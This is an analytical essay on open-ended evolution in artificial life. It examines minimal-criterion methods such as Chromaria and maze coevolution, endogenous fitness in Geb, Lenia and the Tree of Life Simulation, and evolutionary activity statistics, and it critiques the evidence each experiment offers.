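A bacterium that can't build a copy of itself leaves no descendants. In nature, self-reproduction therefore both produces offspring and sets a minimum requirement that every lineage must meet in every generation. Software can produce the offspring instead, as it did in the polynomial soup, where programs solved more tasks when the system copied them. If open-ended evolution depends on the minimum requirement, a designer could keep that requirement without self-reproduction.

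A minimal criterion is a pass-or-fail requirement that an individual must meet before it may reproduce, with no ranking of those that pass. Soros, Cheney and Stanley, in *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, describe the criterion on Earth as surviving and physically copying oneself. They see this as one possibility among many. An artificial world could require something unrelated to copying and have an algorithm do the copying.

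### The case for a threshold

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced a minimum requirement for reproduction in 2010 to fix a problem with novelty search. Rewarding new behaviour worked well for simulated robots in a closed maze, which limited how they could behave. But when the robots could leave the maze, the search was less effective because they could keep reaching new places outside without solving it. Their method, minimal criteria novelty search, discards every robot that fails a basic test, such as staying inside the maze, and then selects for novelty among the rest. In two maze experiments, it found solutions more consistently than plain novelty search or selection by a fitness score.

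Later work also dropped the ranking by novelty and kept only the threshold. Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, object that selecting by score can discard the steps that lead to later discoveries, the same objection others make to fixed objectives. With a threshold, every organism that passes may reproduce, including one with an innovation that doesn't benefit it yet.

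The harmful mutation that disabled NAND in Avida, just before EQU appeared, is an example of what they mean. Under a pass-or-fail rule that only required programs to copy themselves, this mutation would not have put the lineage at a disadvantage.

However, Avida also shows the limits of a threshold. Soros and colleagues treat self-copying as Avida's minimal criterion. Every lineage had to meet it, yet none evolved EQU when only EQU earned a reward. A threshold lets lineages that meet it change without penalty, but it doesn't favor complexity beyond what it requires. Advocates of minimal criteria have to explain what else would favor greater complexity.

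### Soros and Stanley's four conditions

Soros and Stanley's explanation is part of a list of four conditions, which they believe any open-ended world must satisfy. They take for granted what all evolution needs, such as a workable genetic representation and enough room to evaluate every individual. The conditions are:

1. Individuals should have to meet some nontrivial minimal criterion before they can reproduce. This stops the population from degenerating into trivial behaviour, because no lineage can persist below the required level. The criterion should involve interacting with the world in some way. If it is too easy, the results will be dull, and if it is too demanding, evolution has little room to search.
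2. The evolution of new individuals should create novel opportunities for meeting the criterion. A path from simple organisms to complex ones is open only if every organism along it can reproduce, so new ways of qualifying have to keep appearing. Soros and Stanley think that only evolution can supply them, since no person could write an endless ladder of tasks. Their example is the giraffe, which could not have evolved before there were trees.
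3. Individuals should decide for themselves how and where they interact with the world. Otherwise the designer would have to pick out the best opportunities for them, including opportunities that did not exist when the run began.
4. The potential size and complexity of phenotypes should be unbounded in principle. Any real world has limits, but the way a system represents its organisms should not be what stops them from becoming more complex.

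If organisms must meet a minimal criterion to reproduce, evolution can't begin until at least one of them meets it. Most evolutionary algorithms don't have this problem because they have no minimal criterion. They start with random individuals and give all of them some chance of reproducing. The soups of random programs avoid the problem differently, because programs there persist and rewrite each other before any of them can reproduce.

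Soros and Stanley's list includes neither self-reproduction nor fitness. They explicitly allow the system to create the offspring and the designer to choose the criterion, which could be some complex task. They regard fitness in nature as a by-product of the criterion life must meet. Taylor's list emphasizes reproduction but otherwise has a lot in common with theirs. He also asks for a practically unlimited diversity of individuals and interactions, individuals that can have more complex offspring, mutational pathways between viable organisms, and a drive for continued evolution.

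Soros and Stanley built an artificial world to test their claim that each of their conditions is necessary. They don't claim that the conditions are sufficient.

### How Chromaria works

The world, Chromaria, is a flat white square with a coloured border. Its inhabitants, the Chromarians, are coloured shapes that travel around looking for a place to plant themselves. Soros and Stanley made Chromaria unlike Earth to show that the conditions don't depend on familiar features of life such as predators and prey.

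A Chromarian's genotype consists of two small networks that generate patterns. One determines the body's shape and colours. The other sets the connection strengths in a controller, a much larger neural network with up to 30,448 connections. The controller receives signals from a compass and from a grid of 100 colour sensors, half of them under the front of the body and half just ahead of it. Its outputs control the Chromarian's turning and speed, and whether it tries to plant.

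In the 2014 version, each new Chromarian goes through these steps:

1. The system takes the next parent in a queue and creates a mutated offspring at the centre of the world.
2. The offspring moves around for up to 200 time steps.
3. If its planting output gets high enough, it stops for good, and the system compares its colours with the colours under its sensors. Planting close to the starting point doesn't count, so a Chromarian has to travel.
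4. If the colours match well enough, the body stays there for the rest of the run and the Chromarian joins the queue of parents. If not, the system removes it.
5. The queue has room for 100 parents. Once it is full, each new parent displaces the oldest one.

To compare colours, the system sorts the pixels of the body into eight colours, does the same for the pixels under the sensors, and adds up the differences:

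$$d = \sum_{i=1}^{8} |a_i - b_i|$$

Here $a_i$ is the share of the body with colour $i$, and $b_i$ is the share of the sensed ground with that colour. Planting succeeds if $d$ is less than 1. For example, a body that is 60% blue and 40% magenta can plant on solid blue ground, because $d$ is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8.

Soros and Stanley describe this as a tolerance of 12.5%, since 1 is an eighth of 8. The rule they state is much looser, because each set of shares adds up to 1 and $d$ can therefore never exceed 2. A value below 1 means only that more than half of the colour matches.

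At first, Chromarians can match only the colours of the border. Once a Chromarian has planted, later ones can sense its body and plant on it. A Chromarian with a new colour therefore creates a new kind of place to plant, which is how Chromaria meets the condition about novel opportunities. This is also how a simple world can develop complicated surroundings that nobody designed.

Soros and Stanley say that Chromaria has no explicit competition, because every organism that plants eventually gets to reproduce. But lineages still compete for places in the queue. Suppose two lineages hold equal numbers of places, and the offspring of one plant successfully 60% of the time and those of the other 30% of the time. The first lineage adds two new parents for every one the second adds, while the system removes parents by age alone, so the first will tend to take over the queue. Differences in reproductive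 success thus appear in Chromaria although no rule ranks organisms, which fits Soros and Stanley's view of fitness as a by-product.

### Chromarians that can't sense each other

The 2014 experiment tested the condition about novel opportunities. Soros and Stanley used two worlds, one bordered in magenta and blue and the other in cyan and blue. For each world they needed a starting Chromarian that could already plant. They bred its body by choosing among variants by hand, and used novelty search to find a controller for it.

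They then ran each of the two worlds five times in its standard form and five times as a control. Each run lasted 50,000 reproductions. In the control runs, Chromarians could not sense each other, so the border and the white background remained the only places to plant, no matter how many bodies accumulated.

In every standard run, the population spread beyond the border and diversified in colour. This never happened in a control run. In the magenta world, the standard runs usually produced rings in which mostly black Chromarians surrounded the middle of the world. Chromarians of this kind were absent at the start.

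To put a number on the difference, Soros and Stanley sampled each Chromarian's position ten times during its life and measured how much these positions varied from one Chromarian to another:

| World | Average variance, standard runs | Average variance, control runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cyan and blue border | 1,272.9 | 379.8 |
| Magenta and blue border | 1,579.4 | 625.3 |

The difference was statistically significant in both worlds. Soros and Stanley concluded that one of their conditions is necessary for open-ended evolution.

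This conclusion goes too far, partly because of the measure. Variance in position measures how widely Chromarians roam, and those in the control runs had far fewer places where they could plant, so some of the difference follows from the set-up. The measure also gives a single figure for a whole run, so it can't be used to tell whether new behaviour was still appearing at the end or had stopped after 10,000 reproductions.

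The control also changed two things at once, because hiding the planted bodies removed both new places to plant and almost everything a Chromarian could steer by. Some of the lost variety may be due to having less to steer by rather than fewer places to plant. An experimenter could separate the two effects by letting Chromarians see the planted bodies but not plant on them.

The word "necessary" raises a more basic difficulty. An experiment could show that an ingredient is necessary, at least in one world, if that world were open-ended with the ingredient and not without it. Soros and Stanley claim only "some open-ended dynamics" for their standard runs, but they have good evidence that Chromarians produce more variety when they can make opportunities for each other. This result is still useful because it comes from a world in which the experimenters wrote the criterion for reproduction and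 the system did all the copying.

### Stricter and looser requirements

Soros, Cheney and Stanley tested the criterion in 2016. They changed some details of Chromaria so that offspring started life where their parent had planted and could not plant during their first 25 time steps. They then varied how closely a Chromarian's colours had to match the ground. In other runs, they removed the criterion, so every Chromarian had an offspring whatever it did.

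Each of the 50 runs started from the same Chromarian and continued for 350,000 reproductions, which took five to seven days. The researchers sorted bodies into 216 bins by their proportions of red, green and blue, and counted how many bins the population filled over a whole run. They also counted how many separate clusters of neighbouring bins the parents occupied at any one time, to measure how far the population had spread apart.

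| Criterion | Runs | Colour that has to match | Bins filled, of 216 | Separate clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (95%) | 10 | more than 80% | 51 | 1.3 |
| Moderate (87.5%) | 20 | more than 50% | 178.5 | 2.2 |
| Forgiving (75%) | 10 | any at all | 216 | 8.6 |
| None | 10 | none | 216 | 12.2 |

The percentages in the first column come from the researchers. The third column gives their equivalents under the matching formula, where the three thresholds correspond to values of $d$ below 0.4, 1 and 2.

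With the strict criterion, the world hardly changed over hundreds of thousands of reproductions. Most new colours matched nothing, so the population stayed close to the magenta and blue of its ancestor. Its members did evolve some skill at responding to their surroundings, such as turning left at an edge between magenta and blue and then planting on a patch of white.

The moderate criterion allowed more complicated bodies, which made the colours on the ground harder to interpret. Many Chromarians came to ignore the colours and steer by compass, moving in a smooth arc until they faced a particular direction and then planting. The forgiving criterion produced the widest range of behaviour.

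Without a criterion, colours spread at least as widely as in any other runs, but behaviour deteriorated, with Chromarians following simple paths and often crashing into walls. The share that planted successfully dropped to zero, even though any attempt to plant would have succeeded. In the runs with a criterion, that share rose steadily and roughly doubled. Since only planted bodies remain visible, the worlds without a criterion eventually stopped changing. Soros and colleagues took this as confirmation that open-ended evolution needs a minimal criterion.

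### A threshold, or just selection?

In the runs without a criterion, planting made no difference to how many offspring a Chromarian had. Selection therefore did not remove mutations that weakened the tendency to plant, and these accumulated until no Chromarians planted. Ordinary evolutionary theory predicts this loss for any ability that no longer affects reproduction. Fish that live in dark caves similarly lose their sight.

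The runs without a criterion had no selection of any kind, so they can show only that Chromaria needs some selection. Selection by a fitness score might have preserved planting just as well. To find out whether a threshold is better than a score, an experimenter would need a third set of runs in which Chromarians with closer colour matches had more offspring and everything else stayed the same. Neither Chromaria experiment included such runs. Lehman and Stanley's maze experiments did include a fitness score, but the method that beat it combined a threshold with a ranking by novelty, and the aim was to solve a maze.

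The results for different levels of strictness suggest that strong selection reduces variety. Soros and colleagues point out that a stricter criterion makes a population converge, much as stronger selection does in an ordinary genetic algorithm. This fits Nathaniel Virgo's suggestion at the York workshop that weaker selection might help open-endedness. But the results also suggest that the choice between a threshold and a score matters less than how many individuals either one eliminates. A lenient score might do as well as a lenient threshold, and a strict threshold has already done badly.

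In the forgiving runs, if the matching rule works as published, it rejected only Chromarians that shared no colour with the ground. The others had to do little more than travel for a while and then try to plant. Yet this was enough to keep planting going, and it produced more varied behaviour than the stricter rules did. The "nontrivial" requirement in the first condition may therefore not have to be very demanding.

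The colour measures can't show whether the runs without a criterion had stagnated. Those runs filled every bin and had the most separate clusters, so by these measures they were the most diverse. The evidence of stagnation comes from planting and from watching what the Chromarians did. That evidence is reasonable, since random colours on creatures that crash into walls aren't adaptive novelty. But the count of filled bins, the most direct measure of new forms, doesn't support the conclusion that these runs stagnated. It is also a poor measure of open-endedness, because it can't register anything new once all 216 bins are full.

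All of this evidence comes from one world, where the novelty consists of new colours and new ways of finding a place to plant. This novelty is mostly exploratory by Taylor's grades. A claim about every possible open-ended system would need support from worlds that work very differently.

Kachler and Miras (2023), in *Open-endedness induced through a predator-prey scenario using modular robots*, tried the idea in one such world by simulating 30 spider-shaped robots, some predators and some prey. They repeated the experiment ten times. The robots all had the same walking ability, and evolution worked on a small network that steered them. A predator reproduced when it caught a prey. A prey reproduced if it happened to be the nearest one, and close enough, when a predator starved. Kachler and Miras expected open-ended evolution to depend on an explicit criterion for reproduction, which only the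 predators had.

The predators improved. The system gave about a third of new robots a random network and the rest an inherited one, so about 66% of successful hunters should have had inherited networks if inheritance made no difference. The actual figure was 72.5%. Among the prey caught, 65% had inherited networks, so inheriting a network from a successful parent did not help prey to escape. Predators also closed in on their targets at 1.95 centimetres per second on average, while prey moved away at 0.67.

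Kachler and Miras suggest that the prey's vaguer criterion may have put less pressure on them to improve. This is possible, but the experiment provides only weak evidence for it, because predators and prey differed in much more than the clarity of their criteria. The prey's rule also gave them a reason to stay near predators, which conflicts with running away. A proper test would compare the same species with and without an explicit criterion. The predators did become better hunters, but that is adaptation to one task, which any genetic algorithm can produce.

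Cisneros notes that whenever researchers identify a requirement for open-ended evolution, they later have to refine it as new evidence appears. The evidence supports a modest refinement of the minimal criterion. Reproduction must depend on organisms doing something, and it probably helps if many different organisms can do it.

### Who sets the requirement?

Taylor objects that the minimal criterion, which might appeal to people who reject fitness functions, leaves the designer in charge. He says that algorithms such as minimal criteria novelty search avoid any notion of objective fitness but still have an extrinsic evaluation function at their core.

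Chromaria fits this description. Its designers wrote the matching rule and chose the threshold, and neither can evolve. Soros and colleagues could not have varied the strictness of the criterion otherwise.

Despite Taylor's objection, the criterion still differs from an ordinary fitness function, because what it takes to satisfy the same rule depends on the population. A black Chromarian fails in a world of magenta and blue but succeeds once other dark bodies have planted there. In Taylor's notation, the evaluation function is extrinsic but still depends on the biotic context $c_b$. Chromaria therefore partly meets the demand that evaluation arise within the population, but it doesn't meet the demand for self-reproduction.

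Brant and Stanley (2017), in *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, evolve two populations, one of mazes and one of neural networks that try to solve them. According to Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, a network may reproduce if it solves at least one maze in the current population, and a maze may reproduce if at least one network solves it. The designer writes the form of this rule, but each population determines how hard it is for the other to satisfy. In Chromaria, by contrast, the experimenter chooses the threshold.

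Suppose a mutation adds a wall to a maze, and one network can still solve the maze. The new maze qualifies and has offspring. A network that can solve only this maze now qualifies as well, although it would have failed before the maze existed. Its offspring may solve other mazes that no earlier network could, and so on.

In a single run, Brant and Stanley obtained a broad range of increasingly complex mazes and of successful routes through them. They didn't rank individuals by novelty, so they needed neither a measure of how much behaviours differ nor an archive of past behaviour. This removes two more of the designer's decisions. Brant and Stanley present their method as a step towards open-ended algorithms and don't claim to have reached open-endedness.

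Wang and colleagues identify two weaknesses in the method. A network that gets through a maze is under no pressure to get better at it, so the system never shows how well a network could do. The system also deletes any new maze that no current network can solve, even if one of them could learn to solve it with a little practice. Their own algorithm, POET, keeps such problems and trains agents on them.

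The second weakness is that harder mazes have no advantage over easy ones, because an easy maze always qualifies as long as some network can solve it. According to Wang and colleagues, mazes can therefore become more complex only through drift, the accumulation of changes that selection neither favours nor opposes. If the mazes start simple, random changes will produce some complicated ones, since there is more room to become complicated than to become simpler. But drift may not keep raising complexity at a useful rate.

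Minimal criterion coevolution has the same problem as the Avida populations that earned a reward only for EQU, in that lineages can become more complex but nothing pushes them to. As the mazes evolve, they do open new routes for the lineages, which Avida's fixed list of tasks could not do. But they can't change the kind of task, because the networks only ever have to find a way through a maze, however elaborate it becomes.

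## Organisms that change each other's chances

Mazes and networks in Brant and Stanley's system affect each other's chances of reproducing. Organisms in nature do so in many more ways, as food, rivals, mates and shelter. Channon designed Geb so that all selection would come from the agents' effects on each other, and Taylor's argument for a changing fitness landscape also relies on such effects. If Channon and Taylor are right, ecological interaction is the most important part of endogenous fitness, and a designer might be able to provide it without making the organisms copy themselves.

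### Why change stops on a fixed landscape

Suppose a population contains two types of organism that have no effect on each other. On average, each A leaves 1.2 offspring and each B leaves 1.1. Every generation therefore multiplies the ratio of As to Bs by 1.2/1.1, or about 1.09. If A starts as a rare mutant with 1% of the population, the ratio is 1 to 99. For A to reach 99%, the ratio has to become 99 to 1, which is 99 × 99 = 9,801 times as large. This takes

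$$t = \frac{\ln 9801}{\ln(1.2/1.1)} \approx 106 \text{ generations}$$

After that, selection causes almost no further change. A mutant with a fitness of 1.3 would set off another replacement, and a rich landscape could contain many such improvements. But each improvement can spread through the population only once, so change ends when no reachable mutation is fitter than what the population already has.

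Now suppose that fitness depends on who else is around, as in the game of rock, paper, scissors. Rock does well when scissors are common and badly when paper is common, and the same goes for the other two types and their own victims and enemies. If $r$, $p$ and $s$ are the three types' shares of the population, a simple model is

$$\frac{dr}{dt} = r(s-p), \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = p(r-s), \qquad \frac{ds}{dt} = s(p-r)$$

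With 50% rock, 30% paper and 20% scissors, paper grows at a rate of 0.3, while rock shrinks at 0.1 and scissors at 0.2. Paper soon takes the lead. This helps scissors, and the rise of scissors then helps rock. The three growth rates always add up to zero, which keeps the product $rps$ constant, so no type can die out and the lead keeps changing for ever. (A real population is finite, so chance would eventually eliminate one type, and one of the other two would then take over.)

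This landscape never stops changing, but after a million cycles the population still consists of rock, paper and scissors, and none of them has improved. An endlessly changing landscape is therefore not enough to produce endless novelty.

### How organisms move the landscape

Taylor identifies 13 ways organisms can affect how they are made, evaluated and reproduced during evolution. Five of these change evaluation, and he argues that any lasting drive to explore new phenotypes must come from those five.

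Two of the five routes work through the physical surroundings. A beaver's dam turns a stream into a pond, which changes what helps the beaver's descendants and the fish survive. A third route is the direct effect of one organism on another. Faster foxes catch the slower hares, so the next generation of hares is faster, and the slower foxes then go hungry. Biologists call this an arms race. The remaining two routes are selective breeding by an intelligent species, either of itself or of other species, as in farming.

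An arms race can cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, or continue in one direction until it reaches a physical limit, such as how fast a hare can run. New species can contribute more to open-endedness by creating the new opportunities that Soros and Stanley ask for. Tierra's parasites, for example, could not have existed until there were neighbours whose copying code they could use. If each new kind of organism creates an opportunity for at least one more, the opportunities need never run out.

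Taylor's earlier poster, *Exploring the concept of open-ended evolution*, uses "connectedness" for whatever makes an organism's fitness depend on its surroundings, including other organisms. A designer can build it in through food webs, or through shared physics that lets organisms push each other or send signals. Food webs require the world to conserve matter, which many artificial worlds don't do. Without conservation, organisms have no need to recycle matter, so none of them has to live off what another has eaten or left behind.

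A designer could also change the fitness landscape from outside by setting new tasks, but would eventually run out of them. Connectedness is attractive because the organisms supply the changes themselves. In Chromaria, populations never spread beyond the border if organisms could not sense each other, which gives some support to the idea that connectedness matters.

### Counting what lasts

*A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) proposes a test for telling novelty from mere change, based on a measure called evolutionary activity. The experimenter decides what to count as a component, which could be a gene, a whole genotype or a family of species. Each component has a counter that goes up by one for every time step in which the component exists, so its activity $a_i(t)$ is its age. The reasoning is that useful components tend to last.

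The number of components present at a given time is the diversity, $D$. Adding up all their counters gives the total activity, which equals $D$ multiplied by the mean activity. A further statistic, new activity, looks only at components whose age lies within a narrow band:

$$A_{new}(t) = \frac{1}{D(t)} \sum_{i:\; a_0 \le a_i(t) \le a_1} a_i(t)$$

The band starts at roughly the age where luck no longer explains a component's survival well. If components keep entering the band, evolution is still producing adaptations.

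Bedau and colleagues run a "neutral shadow" alongside the real system to find out how long components last by luck. Each birth or death in the real system triggers the same event in the shadow. The shadow has the same mutation rate, but which organisms reproduce or die is random, so being well adapted can't help a genotype last there. Activity counts as adaptive only if it exceeds the shadow's.

The test classifies the rock-paper-scissors population correctly. All three types persist, so total activity rises by three at every step without limit. But once all three are older than the upper end of the band, new activity stays at zero.

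Bedau and colleagues sort evolving systems into three classes, using activity in excess of the shadow's:

| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no adaptive activity | bounded | zero | zero | all the shadows; Echo with extreme mutation rates |
| 2: bounded activity | bounded | positive | bounded | Echo with moderate mutation and frequent interaction |
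| 3: unbounded activity | unbounded | positive | bounded | the fossil record |

Echo is an artificial ecosystem by the computer scientist John Holland. Its agents fight, trade and mate, depending on whether strings of letters in their genotypes match, and an agent reproduces once it has collected enough letters to copy its genotype. Bedau and colleagues described fitness in Echo as endogenous and considered the system an especially promising candidate for complex evolution. They varied the mutation rate, the probability of interaction and a tax on agents' resources, each across its whole workable range, but Echo never got beyond class 2. With almost no mutation, there was usually only one genotype at a time, and with very high mutation, agents didn't pass on any genotype intact often enough for it to become established.

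Only the fossil record reached class 3. One of the two fossil datasets covered 7,111 families from all kingdoms of life, and the number of families kept growing over roughly the past half billion years. This result is less secure than it looks. There is no shadow for life on Earth, so Bedau and colleagues assumed that any family that left fossils was well adapted. They also acknowledge that recent rocks are better sampled than old ones, which makes diversity seem to rise more than it did.

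### Geb

Channon's Geb was the first artificial system to reach class 3. Channon describes its world in *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* as a 20 by 20 grid that wraps around at the edges and holds at most one agent per square. An agent can mate with the agent in front of it, kill that agent, turn left, turn right or move forward. A neural network controls these actions and takes its inputs from the networks of nearby agents.

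Geb has no food or energy. Agents die only when another agent kills them or a newborn takes their square. During mating, the newborn takes the square of the agent in front if the square behind that agent is occupied. An agent's success therefore depends entirely on what it and the others do. Each agent's genotype is a string of bits that encodes rules for how its network develops. Genotypes start as a single bit and can grow longer over the generations.

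In every run, the first species to dominate consisted of agents that turned in circles while trying to kill and mate. Signals from their neighbours kept them active, so agents in a group kept each other spinning, and an attacker had to time its approach exactly. Their killing also left empty squares, where other agents could live for a while. Some of these evolved into "rebels", whose networks picked up the signals that the circling agents sent each other. A rebel used these signals to turn towards an enemy and hold its direction while it attacked.

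Further species seemed to follow, but their networks were too complicated for Channon to work out what they did, so he used activity statistics to test whether evolution was continuing. His components were parts of the developmental rules, and he counted only rules that agents used. He ran Geb 20 times with shadows. The typical run he reports lasted six million time steps and included more than 580 million births. Total and mean activity kept rising during that run, and new activity stayed positive. Three of the 20 runs failed because the population effectively died out or its only species stopped reproducing.

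Channon then found two weaknesses in the test he had just passed. After millions of steps of random selection, a shadow has little in common with the population it is meant to track, so it no longer shows how chance alone would have changed that population. Mean activity is also a poor guide, because a single component that lasts forever can make it grow without limit.

He therefore reset the shadow every 1,000 steps to match the real population, subtracted its activity component by component, and added the median to the statistics. In 15 of 20 new runs, median activity still grew without apparent limit and new activity stayed positive. The other five died out or stagnated, which Channon attributes to the small population. According to the abstract of Channon's *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb* (2019), no other system has been classed as open-ended by this stricter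 version of the test.

### What the verdict on Geb is worth

Total activity grows in both Geb and the fossil record, but for opposite reasons. In the fossil record, the number of families grows while their mean activity stays bounded. In Geb, the components grow older, but diversity can't grow because a network has at most 20 neurons and the world holds at most 400 agents, with little room for more than a couple of species. Bedau and colleagues had mentioned growth in component age as a possible form of unbounded evolution, but had never observed it. Channon gives it its own subclass within class 3, but a small world that keeps accumulating old, useful genes is still very different from a biosphere that keeps adding new families.

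The statistics also can't show what the new components do. Channon says that new behaviours in Geb become impossible in practice to understand or even identify as they emerge. New rules keep becoming established, but this could mean a succession of new strategies or endless small adjustments to circling and attacking. Packard and colleagues point out that statistics can only cover kinds of entity that the experimenter specified in advance. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* adds that the choice of components is arbitrary and that the test misses components that acquire new functions. These problems can make a system look more or less inventive than it is.

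Packard and colleagues report that the complexity of the most complex individual in Geb grows only logarithmically when Channon enlarges the world and raises the limit on neurons together. Each doubling adds about the same amount of complexity, so steady growth would need worlds that grow exponentially.

Some evidence suggests that the test is not easy to pass by accident. Channon reports that Stout and Spector deliberately tried to reach class 3 with systems that nobody would consider lifelike, and failed. They concluded that sustained innovation needs a fitness function that keeps changing while earlier adaptations stay useful. Geb seems to meet both conditions. The Geb experiments lack a version with the same agents and an external fitness function. Channon compared natural selection with random selection, so his results show that selection matters, but not that it has to be endogenous.

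### Other worlds without a selector

Endogenous selection by other organisms does not seem to be enough for unbounded evolution, because a recent world that has it, the Tree of Life Simulation, did not do as well as Geb. In this simulation, agents on a grid eat each other. Each agent inherits traits such as speed, lifespan and the energy it can store, as well as sensors that detect prey with particular traits, so a change in one species' speed can hide it from another's sensors. *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests* (de Pinho and Sinapayen, 2026) reports a revised test of the simulation, covering 20 runs of two million steps each.

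Total activity looked unbounded in eight runs, bounded in four and unclear in eight. But after de Pinho and Sinapayen subtracted the shadow's activity, no run passed, and new activity was almost always zero. They judged the curves by eye. They also counted only individual trait values, such as a speed of 3, and allow that the simulation might pass if they counted individuals or species instead. Still, eight runs passed the basic test, so the statistics can be misleading without a shadow.

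In *Towards Large-Scale Simulations of Open-Ended Evolution in Continuous Cellular Automata*, Chan (2023) worked with Lenia, a smooth version of Conway's Game of Life. In the Game of Life, each square of a grid is alive or dead. A dead square comes to life if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live square survives if two or three are. Lenia replaces these two states with continuous values, and some of its patterns move, repair themselves and copy themselves.

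People had already bred Lenia patterns by keeping the ones that were fast, novel or looked interesting. This produced patterns that swarm, emit smaller patterns and take on different forms. Chan tried to get similar results without a selector, in a world of 512 by 1,024 cells. Each location in the world stored genes, and patterns survived if they stayed intact and won the competition for space.

At a normal mutation rate, copies of the first pattern filled the world and evolution stopped. At five times that rate, many different patterns appeared, but a flickering mass that Chan calls "goo" eventually covered everything. Chan then added a penalty that altered the genes inside any pattern that grew too large. Some interesting creatures evolved, though they were less diverse than before. Eventually the world either died out or filled with an expanding pattern that escaped the penalty. Chan concluded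 that the experiments had not achieved open-ended evolution.

Competition for space in Lenia rewarded whatever spread fastest, and the winner destroyed the other organisms that might have kept changing the fitness landscape. Chan suggests conserving matter, so that a pattern can grow only by taking matter from elsewhere. Taylor's argument about food webs would also support this change. In an unpublished simulation by Erwan Plantec that did conserve matter, 144 species competed until a few species and some alliances between species dominated. This was a better outcome than a takeover by one fast-spreading pattern, but diversity still fell.

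### Competition with the designer still in charge

Organisms can also determine each other's fitness when an algorithm selects and copies them. Turney (2020), in *Symbiosis Promotes Fitness Improvements in the Game of Life*, evolved starting patterns for a two-player version of that game. Each player has a colour, a new live square takes the colour of most of its live neighbours, and the player whose colour gains more squares wins. A pattern's fitness was the share of games it won against the rest of a population of 200. The algorithm chose parents by their fitness, and each new pattern replaced the least fit one.

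Since every win is someone else's loss, average fitness in the population is always 50%, however good the patterns become. To measure progress, Turney had the 50 fittest patterns in each generation play against random patterns of the same size and density. He compared four versions of the system, with 12 runs of 100 generations for each:

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Patterns of a fixed 5 by 5 size, with mutation | stopped improving at about generation 30 |
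| Patterns can also grow and shrink | kept improving slowly |
| Sexual reproduction added | no significant difference from the version before |
| Occasional fusion of two patterns into one | won 93.6% of games by the end |

The fitness landscape of the fixed-size patterns changed with every birth, yet the patterns soon stopped improving. Turney attributes this to the limited information a small pattern can hold. A 5 by 5 grid has $2^{25}$ possible patterns, or about 34 million, and once evolution has found the best of them, fitness can't rise further. But by generation 30 each run had tried only about 6,000 new patterns. The populations may have found something close to the best, or they may have become stuck.

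Fusion, Turney's model of symbiosis, places two patterns side by side and treats them as a single organism from then on. Evolution can then build with larger parts that have already succeeded on their own. Because the opponents are matched in size, size alone can't explain the high win rate. But a win rate can't exceed 100%, so it would soon stop reflecting further progress, and 100 generations are too few to establish whether progress continues.

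In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to run an arms race in Core War, a 1984 game in which programs called warriors share a computer's memory and try to make each other crash. The title refers to the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, the hypothesis that organisms must keep evolving just to keep up with others that are evolving too. As in Tierra, any program can overwrite itself, but in Core War a warrior can also overwrite its opponents.

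The experiment starts with one warrior. In each round, GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, repeatedly rewrites warriors, and an algorithm keeps the best one it has found for each style of play. The winner of the round joins a list of champions, and the next round searches for a warrior that can beat the champions on the list. In a battle between $N$ warriors that lasts $T$ time steps, a warrior's fitness is

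$$\text{Fitness}(w_i) = \sum_{\tau=1}^{T} \frac{N}{T}\,\frac{A^i_\tau}{\sum_j A^j_\tau}$$

where $A^i_\tau$ is 1 if warrior $i$ is still running at step $\tau$ and 0 if not. In other words, the survivors share the points available at each step. If one of two warriors crashes halfway through, it scores 0.5 and the other scores 1.5. The designers wrote this rule, but how well a warrior does under it depends on its opponents.

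Warriors that evolved against a single fixed opponent were specialists, and on average each could beat or tie with only 27.9% of human-written warriors. In 96 runs where warriors evolved against a growing list of champions, they got better and better against human-written opponents they had never faced. Their behaviour also became more alike across runs, although their code stayed as varied as before. Kumar and colleagues compare this to convergent evolution, in which unrelated species evolve similar eyes or wings.

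The list of champions reduced rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. There were 77% fewer of them when new warriors faced as many as ten past champions instead of only the latest. But as the list grows, each new champion makes up a smaller share of the opposition, so the fitness landscape changes less and less from round to round.

The convergence was weak, and Kumar and colleagues estimate that it would take an exponential number of rounds to complete. They also defined a warrior's behaviour by its scores against human-written warriors, which could hide new tactics that led to similar scores. Even so, their arms race produced more capable warriors rather than a widening range of them, although the game's programs can in principle carry out any computation.

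In both experiments, patterns and warriors changed each other's chances of reproducing, but selection was not endogenous because the experimenters controlled which ones reproduced. A designer can therefore have a changing fitness landscape without giving up control of selection, although neither experiment shows that such a landscape can produce novelty indefinitely.

### What interaction can't supply

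Taylor's view that a moving landscape leads only to exploratory novelty suggests why all these worlds might produce disappointing results. Agents in the Tree of Life Simulation can evolve any speed or lifespan, but no traits outside the simulation's list. Geb's agents can find new ways to combine their five actions, but competition can't give them a new action.

Taylor uses two interlocking cogwheels to illustrate how a world's materials and laws can supply the higher grades of novelty. Changing the wheels' size or speed produces only new kinds of rotation. But if one of the axles also drives a rod that strikes a metal sheet on every turn, the machine makes a regular sound. This is transformational novelty, because an observer who had thought only about rotation would have to add a new concept. It is possible in the real world because metal has acoustic properties as well as mechanical ones.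 In a simulation that modelled only rotation, the rod would make no sound when it struck the sheet.

Most simulated organisms are in a similar position, because their parts have only one kind of property. Taylor notes that the most impressive transformational novelties in artificial evolution have come from physical systems, where physics provides a richness that the designer doesn't have to build in.

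Neural networks have the other feature Taylor looks for, parts that gain new functions when combined, so his framework doesn't rule out stronger novelty in Geb. The rebels' use of their enemies' signals might even qualify as expansive, depending on which concepts an observer starts with.

Taylor's result follows partly from his method, because his formulas take the space of possible organisms as given and so could not have shown that interaction enlarges it. Interaction may still help a population reach the organisms that lead to something new. Taylor borrows an example from Richard Dawkins, the first animal with a body made of repeated segments. It may have been an unremarkable variation, but it led to many new body plans and ways of moving. An arms race could push a lineage towards such a body plan when a fixed fitness landscape would have left it on a nearby peak. In that case, open-ended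 evolution would need both interaction and a rich world, and adding either one alone would achieve little.

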